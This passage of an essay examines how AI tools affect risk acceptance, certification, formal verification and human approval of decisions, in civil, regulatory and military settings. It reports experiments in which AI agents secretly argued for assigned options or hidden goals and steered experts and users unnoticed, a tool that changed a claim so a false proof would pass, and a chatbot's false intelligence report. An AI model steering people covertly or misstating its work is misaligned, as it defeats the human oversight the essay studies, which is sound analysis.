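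An AI tool's risk estimates can be checked against actual failures where failures are common. A company with thousands of small pumps could soon learn whether its tool's estimates were accurate, whereas nobody can check a reactor's core damage estimate against thousands of core accidents. A record of accurate estimates could justify relying on a tool that nobody can fully inspect, as long as the pumps and working conditions stay similar. Such a record would be much harder to build for large generators, which fail rarely.

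AI could also help write a conventional risk assessment. It might search maintenance records for shared causes of failure and propose events that the analysts missed. Specialists could check the finished assessment like any other, even if they could not inspect the AI that helped write it. For rare and severe accidents, this seems a better use of AI than asking it for a single probability.

A more serious difference is that AI can also supply the other considerations. A traditional risk assessment gives managers figures, and they add their own experience and priorities. A language model can estimate the risk, select the alternatives, list their disadvantages and draft the reasons for choosing one. The record might then contain everything NASA asks for, all from one system. The precedent applies to AI only if some of the considerations come from people or separate sources, and those people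 can change the decision.

### The generator under NASA's rule

Suppose the power station adopts NASA's rule. The director acts as the manager, and the company's chief engineer, who does not report to the director, is the technical authority. An elected safety representative speaks for the workers in the turbine hall. Accepting the risk would then require these documents:

| Document | What AI could draft | What a person must do |
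|---|---|---|
| Description of the risk | The possible sequence of failure, the 2% estimate and its uncertainty | The vibration engineer checks them and signs |
| Comparison of alternatives | The likely effects of running normally, running at reduced power and stopping | The director decides which alternatives deserve consideration |
| Measures to reduce the danger | A list of possible measures and their costs | Staff confirm which ones are in place |
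| Acceptance form | The assumptions, the station's total risk and a first version of the reasons | The director decides, corrects the reasons and signs |
| Technical concurrence | A list of missing evidence or inconsistencies | The chief engineer judges all three points and signs |
| Consent for those exposed | A plain explanation of the danger | The safety representative and the workers' supervisors consent or refuse |
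| Report to the next level | The whole report | The director checks it and sends it to the head of generation |

The chief engineer should not review the case with the same tool the director used to write it. If the tool missed a cracked bearing the first time, it would probably miss it again, and both people would sign on the basis of the same mistake.

Suppose the chief engineer refuses to concur after finding that the tool's training data included no generators of this type. The director cannot accept the risk by pointing to the tool's good record elsewhere. The decision goes to the company's head of generation, who could order another analysis, reduce the generator's power or accept the risk with the objection on file. The tool could summarise the disagreement for the head of generation, but the chief engineer should approve the summary of the objection.

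NASA's rules allow its Administrator to consent to a risk on behalf of the public, but a private company cannot give its chief executive that power over people outside the company, such as its neighbours. If a failure could injure them, the company would have to stay within limits set by law or a regulator, whatever is written on its own risk acceptance form.

The acceptance would also need conditions. The director might accept the 2% risk until the next outage, provided that vibration stays below a stated limit. The tool could monitor vibration continuously and report a breach within seconds. If vibration exceeded the limit, the director's acceptance would no longer apply, even if the tool's new estimate were still 2%.

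## Certification: who may sign that something is fit for use

The director's acceptance of the 2% risk ends when the generator stops for its outage. The inspector then certifies the repaired machine. The certificate is a factual claim, and people who never saw the repair will rely on it. Rules on certification therefore deal with the signer as well as the item:

| Setting | Who signs | What the signature asserts | What the signer must do personally | What the signer risks |
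|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft maintenance (EU) | Authorised certifying staff | Staff did the ordered work properly, and no known non-compliance endangers flight | Depends on the licence; some signers must have done the work | Losing the authorisation or licence |
| Engineering design (US) | A licensed professional engineer | The engineer was in charge of the design | Control and supervise the work | Lawsuits, discipline, losing the licence |
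| Medicines (EU) | A Qualified Person | The maker produced and checked the batch as the law and the product's authorisation require | Meet a few legal conditions, and have good grounds for relying on colleagues | Suspension, professional discipline |
| Nuclear licensing (US) | An official, for the regulator | There is reasonable assurance that the plant can run safely | No set personal task; the finding is the agency's | No professional licence at stake |

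### Releasing an aircraft after maintenance

In the EU, certifying staff sign a certificate of release to service on behalf of an approved maintenance organisation. The certificate covers the work ordered, so it does not mean the whole aircraft is free of defects.

Holders of a category A licence may release only simple work that they performed themselves. Holders of a category C licence can release a whole airliner after a major overhaul, relying on colleagues who signed for the individual tasks. AI could help category C staff a great deal by searching thousands of task records for missing signatures and wrong part numbers. It could do less for category A staff, because they apparently could not release work done by a robot, such as a wheel change.

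Certifying staff also need at least six months of relevant maintenance experience in every two-year period. As AI takes over more inspection work, someone could meet that requirement while examining very few parts.

Someone who did the work can still wrongly certify it as fit for use. In 1990, a shift maintenance manager at British Airways replaced a windscreen on a BAC One-Eleven and signed for his own work. He had picked the new bolts by comparing them with the old ones, and 84 of the 90 were slightly too narrow. On the next flight the windscreen blew out and the captain was pulled halfway out of the aircraft, but he survived. A tool that compared part numbers with the catalogue would probably have caught the mistake. A second inspector might have caught it too, but the airline did not have to provide one for that job. EU rules now require maintenance organisations to have a way of catching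 errors after critical tasks, usually an inspection by someone who did not do the work.

### The engineer's seal

State laws in the US generally require a licensed professional engineer to seal the plans for structures such as bridges and public buildings. The seal means the engineer had "responsible charge" of the design. The national council of state licensing boards defines responsible charge in its model law as direct control and personal supervision of the work.

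The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets responsible charge to mean that the engineer takes part from conception to completion, so reviewing finished drawings is not enough. In 2024, the American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy that AI cannot be accountable for a design or replace a professional engineer's judgement.

NSPE's ethics board applied these ideas to AI in an invented case, also in 2024. An engineer used one AI tool to draft a report and another to help produce design documents. The board did not object in principle to either use. The engineer had checked the report thoroughly, but the board criticised them for giving the tool a client's confidential information. They had only skimmed the design documents before sealing them, and the documents lacked safety features that local rules required. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to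 maintain responsible charge of the design.

Taking part from conception to completion is harder to define when a tool produces a complete design in a minute. An engineer who sets the loads, soil conditions and safety margins, then has the tool compare several designs, has made the main engineering decisions. An engineer who only checks the arithmetic in a finished design hasn't made those decisions, even if the check takes a week. NSPE's position seems to allow the first engineer to seal the design but not the second. A design can also contain a choice that nobody noticed making, and the engineer can't control that choice without finding it first.

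Engineers were certifying work drafted by others long before AI. In 1981, two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel, killing 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same continuous rods. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced each rod with two shorter ones, so the lower walkway hung from the upper one and the load on the upper walkway's connections doubled. The structural engineers' firm stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed, but nobody there had calculated whether the connections could carry the load. Missouri later revoked the licences of the project engineer and the engineer who had sealed the structural plans. They could not pass responsibility to the fabricator who had drawn the change, and an engineer who seals an AI tool's draft presumably could not pass it to the tool.

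### Releasing a batch of medicine

A medicine maker in the EU may not release a batch until a Qualified Person certifies that the maker produced and checked it in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. Qualified Persons need a relevant degree and practical experience. When national authorities begin proceedings against a Qualified Person for failing in their duties, they can suspend that person.

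The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice lists three things that the Qualified Person must ensure personally, such as recording the certification in a register. Trained colleagues or contractors may handle another 21, including the tests and the investigation of anything that went wrong during production. The Qualified Person relies on their work but needs continuing assurance that this reliance is justified. The guide's 2011 annex on computer systems allows only Qualified Persons to certify batches electronically, so software may not sign in their place.

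AI is more likely to affect the work the Qualified Person relies on. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used AI to rate the risk posed by deviations from approved procedures. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the company compared several months of ratings, they found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When familiar words such as "sterile" were missing, the model gave low or medium ratings to events that sometimes deserved high ones.

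A Qualified Person who saw only the approved ratings for one batch could not have found this error. The approvals and records were genuine. Somebody had to compare many batches or ask where the training data came from before the Qualified Person could know whether relying on the ratings was justified.

PIC/S, a group of medicines inspectorates, has worked with the European Commission on draft rules for such tools. The draft, *Annex 22*, covers AI in manufacturing tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these critical tasks, it would permit only models that have stopped learning and always give the same output for the same input, and it would exclude generative AI and large language models.

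The draft would also let a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company would then have to document that person's responsibility, keep records of their reviews and monitor how consistently they perform. Depending on the risk, the person might have to review every output. The draft doesn't mention the Qualified Person, so the existing rules on who certifies a batch would still apply.

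Another clause would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, and the company would first have to measure how well its staff do the job. Companies that have never done this could find it uncomfortable, but without that measurement nobody can tell whether the AI is an improvement.

The draft was open for consultation from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. It was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had expected to finish it by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the publication date. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that EMA is reconsidering the exclusion of language models after the consultation and held a workshop in the summer of 2026 to hear from experts about possible safeguards. It also reports that many commenters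 wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on particular technologies.

A model can give the same wrong answer every time. The deviation tool could have fully met the requirement for repeatable outputs while underrating every serious problem at the packaging site. But dropping the requirement would make errors harder to reproduce and investigate.

### The regulator's safety finding

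Before it issues an operating licence by the traditional route, the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the plant can operate without endangering public health and safety. NRC staff review the application and write a safety evaluation to support that finding.

NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists AI uses that the agency has begun or is developing, including reviewing applications to renew licences or raise a reactor's output, reviewing later copies of an advanced reactor design, and writing first drafts of documents. The agency presents AI as a way to help its staff make decisions. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a web page updated in November, also mentions strengthening the review of complex licence applications. The title means AI, which an executive order renamed in federal communications.

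*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper from July, examines how such tools could affect the people who review safety evidence. Adam Stein works at the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation. Most research on automation bias concerns decisions that take seconds or minutes, but a nuclear licence review can take years. Stein accepts that slow review has advantages: reviewers have time to think, several layers of staff can catch a mistake, and they must write down their reasons. But he identifies four ways these protections could weaken.

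The first is habituation. Over months or years, reviewers get used to a tool that is nearly always right, and they may start to treat a lack of warnings as evidence that there is no problem. They may also leave work to the tool because an application can be too long and technical for anyone to absorb fully. If the tool has checked that all the required analyses are present, a reviewer has little incentive to read them again.

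Skills then fade with disuse. An agency could process as many applications as before while losing the people who could tell when the tool was wrong. Finally, responsibility can be shared among so many people that nobody checks. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting an error, at least one will spot it about 88% of the time. If each assumes that the others have looked, and their individual chances drop to 10%, that falls to about 27%, although the file still shows three approvals.

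Stein argues that the important question is whether anyone will catch the AI's error when it makes one. That matters, but an agency also needs to know how many errors its staff missed before. Suppose that reviewers working alone find 80 of every 100 errors in applications, and that a tool finds 95:

| Procedure | Errors missed, familiar design | Errors missed, unfamiliar design |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 20 | 20 |
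| Tool, with reviewers still checking everything independently | 1 | 8 |
| Tool, with reviewers no longer checking | 5 | 40 |

The last column shows the results if the tool finds only 60 of 100 errors in a design unlike those it learned from. On familiar designs, even a complacent agency would miss fewer errors than it did without AI. On a new kind of reactor it would miss twice as many, and its staff might be out of practice by then. Stein's concern is therefore most serious for first-of-a-kind applications. The NRC's plan to use AI on later copies of a design looks safer in this respect, as long as staff keep reviewing the first ones properly.

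Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from regulatory review is still limited because few regulators have used AI at scale. He draws on experiments and accidents in medicine, aviation and air defence, so his four risks are predictions about licence reviewers. They are plausible, and if regulators wait for proof, the habits will already have formed. He also notes that the NRC's guidance on human factors covers the plants it regulates but not the agency's own reviews. The strategic plan's categories for measuring success include productivity and AI adoption. None specifically covers how often reviewers catch a tool's mistakes, although the governance category could include it.

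### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A regulator can keep the power to certify while losing the knowledge its certificates depend on. This happened at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) without any AI.

The FAA certifies that aircraft designs meet its safety requirements. It has long delegated some of the checking, and since 2009 has authorised a unit of Boeing employees to approve much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. For the 737 MAX, the FAA initially let Boeing approve 28 of 87 certification plans. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA kept the final decision and certified the aircraft in March 2017.

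One of the aircraft's new features was MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first designed MCAS to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but later raised this to 2.5 degrees and made the system work at low speeds too. Some FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers did not, and that Boeing had not sent certification documents describing it to the agency. MCAS also relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

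An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The certificate was still legally valid, and the official who signed it had the authority to do so, but the agency lacked good grounds for part of what it certified.

Delegating to AI would differ in some ways from delegating to Boeing employees. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA and responded said they had felt undue pressure, whereas an AI tool at the FAA would have no job at risk. The tool could also compare every version of every document and might have flagged the jump from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but only if Boeing had supplied the new figure. Given only the old safety assessment, even a tool that made no errors would have confirmed a correct analysis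 of a system that Boeing was no longer building.

In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf. Congress also barred the FAA from delegating findings on certain critical design features until the agency has reviewed the assumptions about how people will respond to them. An agency that uses AI could similarly require its own staff to examine the assumptions behind a new design before an AI tool checks the rest. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some individual 737 MAX aircraft, a task the agency had taken over in 2019.

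### When a computer can check the proof

For some properties of software, a person's judgement adds almost nothing to a computer's check. A test shows that a program works on the inputs somebody tried, but a formal proof can cover every possible input. A small, trusted program called a proof checker examines each logical step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow, however convincing it looks.

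Such proofs used to be very expensive. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company and Theorem, which specialises in formal methods, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a few weeks. They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they turned 239 of these tests into statements that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program will finish normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

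*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) describes more proofs than any engineer could read and take responsible charge of in NSPE's sense. No engineer needs to, because the checker verifies the proofs independently of Claude. For the same reason, nobody has to qualify Claude as a tool before using them. Requiring a person to approve each line would slow the work without making the result more certain.

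This is a strong counterexample to the idea that certification always needs human judgement, but the proof covers only particular ways of running each library, on a simplified model of the processor and the operating system. EconoTimes points out that a library may still have other bugs. For instance, a library that reads sensor files could always swap the readings from two bearings without crashing.

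Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved. He writes that the proofs need no outside review, but the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker do. Anthropic and Theorem reduced one source of error by proving facts about the compiled code, which is what the processor runs, so they did not have to assume that the compiler had translated the original program correctly.

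Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof checker cannot establish whether the formal model matches the real program or whether the specification captures what people want. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing the expert's role, but their examples are convincing. In one benchmark, AI-written specifications of real systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code.

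Another example shows how a valid proof can be worthless. Someone gave an AI tool a deliberately false step: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The tool's formal version required *x* to be a whole number. No whole number makes 3^*x* equal 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a checker would accept a proof of the formal version. Only someone who compared it with the original could see that the tool had changed the claim.

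A proof that the MCAS code matched its specification would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because the system did broadly what Boeing had designed it to do. The mistakes were in the specification, which let a single sensor trigger the system, and in Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react.

Somebody therefore has to certify that the specification is right for the way people will use the software. The programmers wrote the fuzz tests to find crashes. Neither they nor Anthropic certified the libraries for use in a power station, so a company that builds one into a generator's controls would have to decide what else the library must do correctly. An independent certifier or regulator would then have to agree that those requirements were sufficient.

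AI could help with that too, for example by raising the possibility of a sensor failure. But Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, argues that specifications never perfectly express what people want from a program. Deciding which omissions are tolerable also involves judging which errors would be worse, which a proof cannot do.

A regulator could approve a formal specification for a whole class of devices, then accept any device with a checked proof that it conforms. Aviation already has a version of this, since a 2011 supplement to its software standard lets developers use formal proofs in place of some tests. People would judge fitness for use once, when they approved the specification, and would have to revisit that judgement if the devices or their uses changed.

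Suppose a checked proof shows that the protection software on the station's generator will stop the machine whenever measured vibration exceeds 7 millimetres per second. The inspector does not need to test every possible reading, but does need to establish that 7 is still the right limit after the repair and that the contractor has reconnected the sensor to the right bearing.

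## How AI analysis can settle a decision before anyone approves it

An inspector deciding whether 7 millimetres per second is still the right vibration limit might start by asking an AI tool. The tool could choose which similar machines to compare, suggest a limit and draft the reasons for it. The inspector can reject all of this, but if they look at nothing else, they have let the tool set the limit.

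A tool can steer a decision like this without producing a single false statement. Suppose the station director has to decide whether to accept the 2% risk of a generator failure. The tool could affect the outcome at four points:

- It selects the evidence. A cost estimate that leaves out possible injuries, for example, favours running.
- It ranks the options. If the list contains only "keep running" and "stop tonight", the director may never consider running at reduced power with part of the turbine hall closed.
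- It sets the default. If the generator keeps running unless the director objects, doing nothing has the same effect as accepting the risk.
- It fixes the pace. A director who receives 40 such requests in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each and no time for other work.

AI companies already depend on this kind of selection when they check their own systems. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report, that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week. People read about 50 of them after more automated filtering and summarising, so even careful reviewers judge only the cases that software has selected.

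### A model of formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described how this can happen between people. In their model, a principal has the formal right to choose one of several projects, and an agent can investigate them and propose one. The projects all look alike to a principal who has no information, and some would be disastrous, so the principal would rather do nothing than pick at random.

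The principal and the agent each learn either everything about the projects or nothing. The principal learns with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and both can raise their chances by working harder. The third column of this table supposes that *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.95, roughly what one might expect of a busy director with a very capable tool:

| Who is informed | What happens | Probability |
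|---|---|---|
| The principal, with or without the agent | The principal chooses their own favourite project | *E* = 20% |
| Only the agent | The principal approves the agent's proposal unexamined | (1 − *E*)*e* = 76% |
| Neither | Nothing happens | (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) = 4% |

The principal has formal authority in every row, but the agent has real authority in the second one. If the agent were informed only half the time, unexamined approvals would fall from 76% to 40%.

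Approving without looking can be sensible. Let *B* be the value to the principal of their own favourite project, and suppose the agent's favourite is worth *αB* to the principal on average. Here *α* measures how closely their aims match, and Aghion and Tirole assume it is above zero. An uninformed principal therefore expects to gain something by approving and gains nothing by refusing. If *α* is 0.9, the principal's expected gain before counting effort is 0.2*B* + 0.76 × 0.9*B*, or about 0.88*B*, compared with 0.2*B* if they ignored the agent.

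In the model, a better agent also makes the principal less likely to investigate. An informed principal gets *B*, while an uninformed one gets *αeB* on average, so the principal gains (1 − *αe*)*B* by becoming informed. With *α* at 0.9, that gain falls from 0.55*B* when the agent is informed half the time to less than 0.15*B* when it is informed 95% of the time. Even a conscientious director might therefore study fewer cases as the station's tool improves, which would lower *E* and further increase unexamined approval.

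Some of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. Its agent works for a private benefit and puts in less effort when the principal is likely to overrule the proposal. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why a principal might supervise lightly or give up formal authority. A vibration tool analyses the data just as thoroughly when the director plans to check the result, so this reason largely disappears.

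An informed agent in the model is also always right, whereas an AI tool can give a confident but wrong answer. The principal in the model knows how closely the agent's aims match their own, but with AI, even the developer may not know this.

The 76% figure also depends on the principal and the agent learning independently. If the director's only source is the tool's summary, the director never counts as informed in the model. *E* is then zero, and the director approves unexamined proposals 95% of the time, even after reading all of the summary.

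### A trial with a hidden coin toss

In Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, people chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues cite this trial alongside Aghion and Tirole. According to Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the researchers wanted to test the common assumption that when experts work with an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence.

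Fifty analysts with experience in estimating cause and effect spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to evaluate a farm advice programme for an invented cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The cooperative's board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3% to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity. Along the way, the analysts made four choices about method. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two options for each:

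| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Changes over time in farms that joined and farms that didn't | Levels in the two groups, adjusted for other differences |
| Farms covered | Those that joined | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |

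Each choice had two defensible options, and a separate coin toss for each analyst determined which one the agent would argue for. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article, the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, not falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

Because a coin toss chose which option each agent argued for, the researchers could compare analysts whose agents had argued for opposite options. If the agent had no influence, analysts would have chosen its side half the time. They chose it 86% of the time, so the coin toss in effect decided about 72% of the choices, and half of the remaining 28% matched by chance. The 76% in the table above is similar only by coincidence, because it was calculated from invented probabilities.

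On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against them.

The effect on the final recommendation was less direct. A separate coin toss decided whether the agent would argue for expanding or ending the programme, but this shifted recommendations by only 17 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The sides assigned on the four earlier choices, however, correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that this happened because each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to carry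 it across the board's threshold. A board member who checked the arithmetic would have found no errors.

The analysts' own accounts showed little of this. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. A signed statement of reasons, like the one NASA requires when a manager accepts a risk, would look the same whether its author had thought of the reasons or taken them from an AI.

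The trial measured how much the agent influenced analysts' choices, not whether those choices were wrong. An analyst who had no strong preference between two reasonable methods lost little by going along with the agent. The participants were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience of analysis or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. The participants were doing an analysis, not approving a finished one, so the 86% does not directly show how often a director would approve a tool's proposal.

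Ordinary tools usually aren't told to take sides, as this agent was, but they may still favour particular methods. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs.

Working with the agent also had advantages. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time was 65 minutes rather than 90. The comparison is weak because only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to. But if the difference is real, an organisation that banned the agent would get more independent choices from its analysts but also many more mistakes.

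### Advisers with hidden aims

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal benefits from approving proposals without examining them because the agent's aims partly match the principal's. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested what happens when an AI adviser's aims don't match the user's and the user can't tell. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes their experiment, which appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in September.

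The 233 participants rated options in everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral. The other two had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and one of them also used established influence techniques. These two advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option by about five to eight times, but 87% and 79% of participants called them helpful in the financial scenarios.

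The participants were ordinary people making minor decisions, so professionals might do better. But the result exposes a weakness in the case for deferring to a good adviser, because users apparently could not tell from how helpful the adviser felt whether it shared their aims. A station director who asked the staff whether they found the vibration tool useful would learn little about whether it favoured the supplier's repair service.

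### What military rules reserve for people

Armed forces have more explicit rules than most organisations about which decisions belong to people. The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was last revised in January 2023. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

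The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the forces may use them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and does not need this review. It can still find and identify possible targets and point them out to the operator, as long as the operator controls the selection.

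The directive's dividing line depends on who selects the target, regardless of who or what produced the list. An operator who picks one of three targets on a screen has selected it, even if software removed 300 others from view. Software that only recommends targets or drafts intelligence reports is even less likely to fall under the directive, because it isn't a weapon.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not binding and covered only that decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* supports this consensus but warns that AI elsewhere in nuclear command and control could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. It recommends that governments also examine conventional sensors and platforms, because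 these too shape what leaders believe is happening.

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters most here because a president who must decide within minutes whether to respond to an attack cannot inspect the radar data, so software that classifies the incoming objects could largely settle the decision.

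In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, but his report could have affected whether his superiors did. An AI system that combined the satellite and radar data into a single probability might have been more accurate, but it could also have hidden that the two disagreed.

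### Targets in Iran and Gaza

Decision-support systems combine data from many sources and suggest targets or plans, while commanders keep the formal authority to approve them. The US military used Anthropic's Claude until a dispute over restrictions on its use. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI on the battlefield* that Anthropic refused to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon cancelled its contract and turned to OpenAI. A ban on autonomous weapons would still allow software to propose any number of targets, as long as a person approved them.

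Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran and helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had each spent 12 hours reviewing the targets, they would have had about 14 minutes for each one. Planners may have checked many of the targets before the war, so the actual review time per target could have been much longer.

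An American missile hit a school and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures: someone missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and computer systems did not share data. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed people. The strike is therefore poor evidence that AI chooses targets badly, but it does show that approval can achieve little when the person giving it never learns the decisive fact.

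In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools that help analysts cross-check information. If the officer's account is accurate, he left the selection of targets almost entirely to the system.

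### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. According to Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), the report circulated across the military that spring, during the war with Iran. It stated that the ship, which was in the Middle East, was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which summarises CNN's account, says an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest.

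The fullest retelling is Brittiney V's *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026), a blog post that campaigns against AI targeting and so needs some caution. According to the post, the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report. One of CNN's sources said the error "almost started a war". Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked into the report and called off the operation.

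On this account, several people missed the mistake. The analyst accepted the chatbot's conclusion, the people who passed the report on did not trace that conclusion back to the manifest, and those who planned the boarding treated it as fact. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A chatbot's guess in an email would probably have prompted questions, but officers usually rely on reports in the standard format because other people have normally checked them.

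Someone caught it in time by asking what the claim was based on. The public accounts, which rest on anonymous sources, don't identify this person or their reason for checking. The check may have been a required step just before the operation, in which case the system worked, though alarmingly late, or the forces may have been lucky that one officer was curious. The Pentagon did not comment.

The chatbot had no power to order anything and apparently did not recommend a boarding. It supplied one false fact, and officers with the proper authority made the decisions that followed. Directive 3000.09 would not have prevented this, and neither would a rule that only people may authorise the use of force, because the officers' decisions already complied with that rule.

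### Human advisers shape decisions too

These problems predate AI. In the US Army's formal planning process, staff officers develop, analyse and compare possible courses of action before the commander approves one at the sixth of seven steps. The commander gives guidance earlier, but the staff largely decide what the choices are. Human analysts can also be disastrously wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies reported that the country had mobile biological weapons laboratories. They relied mainly on an informant known as Curveball, who had made up his account.

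People also fail to notice when someone else's figure has influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment that gave property agents and students listings with manipulated prices. Both groups relied on the listed price equally heavily, but the students admitted it, while the agents mostly insisted they had used their professional judgement. The analysts in the coin-toss trial behaved in much the same way. None of them worked with a human adviser instead, so the trial cannot show that AI steered them more than a respected colleague would have.

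This is a good reply to anyone who thinks decisions were independent before people used AI. It is a less convincing reason to treat an AI tool like another staff officer, because the two differ greatly in some ways.

An AI adviser can produce arguments faster than people can. In experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations.

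By contrast, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found that donations did not differ between participants who discussed them with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants nevertheless rated the chatbot as more rational and convincing than the human adviser. If advisers argued for giving in some conversations and against it in others, they may have changed many minds without changing the average donation. Herdagdelen and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew which side the agent had taken each time. Alternatively, being convincing may matter less when people already know what they want to do with their money.

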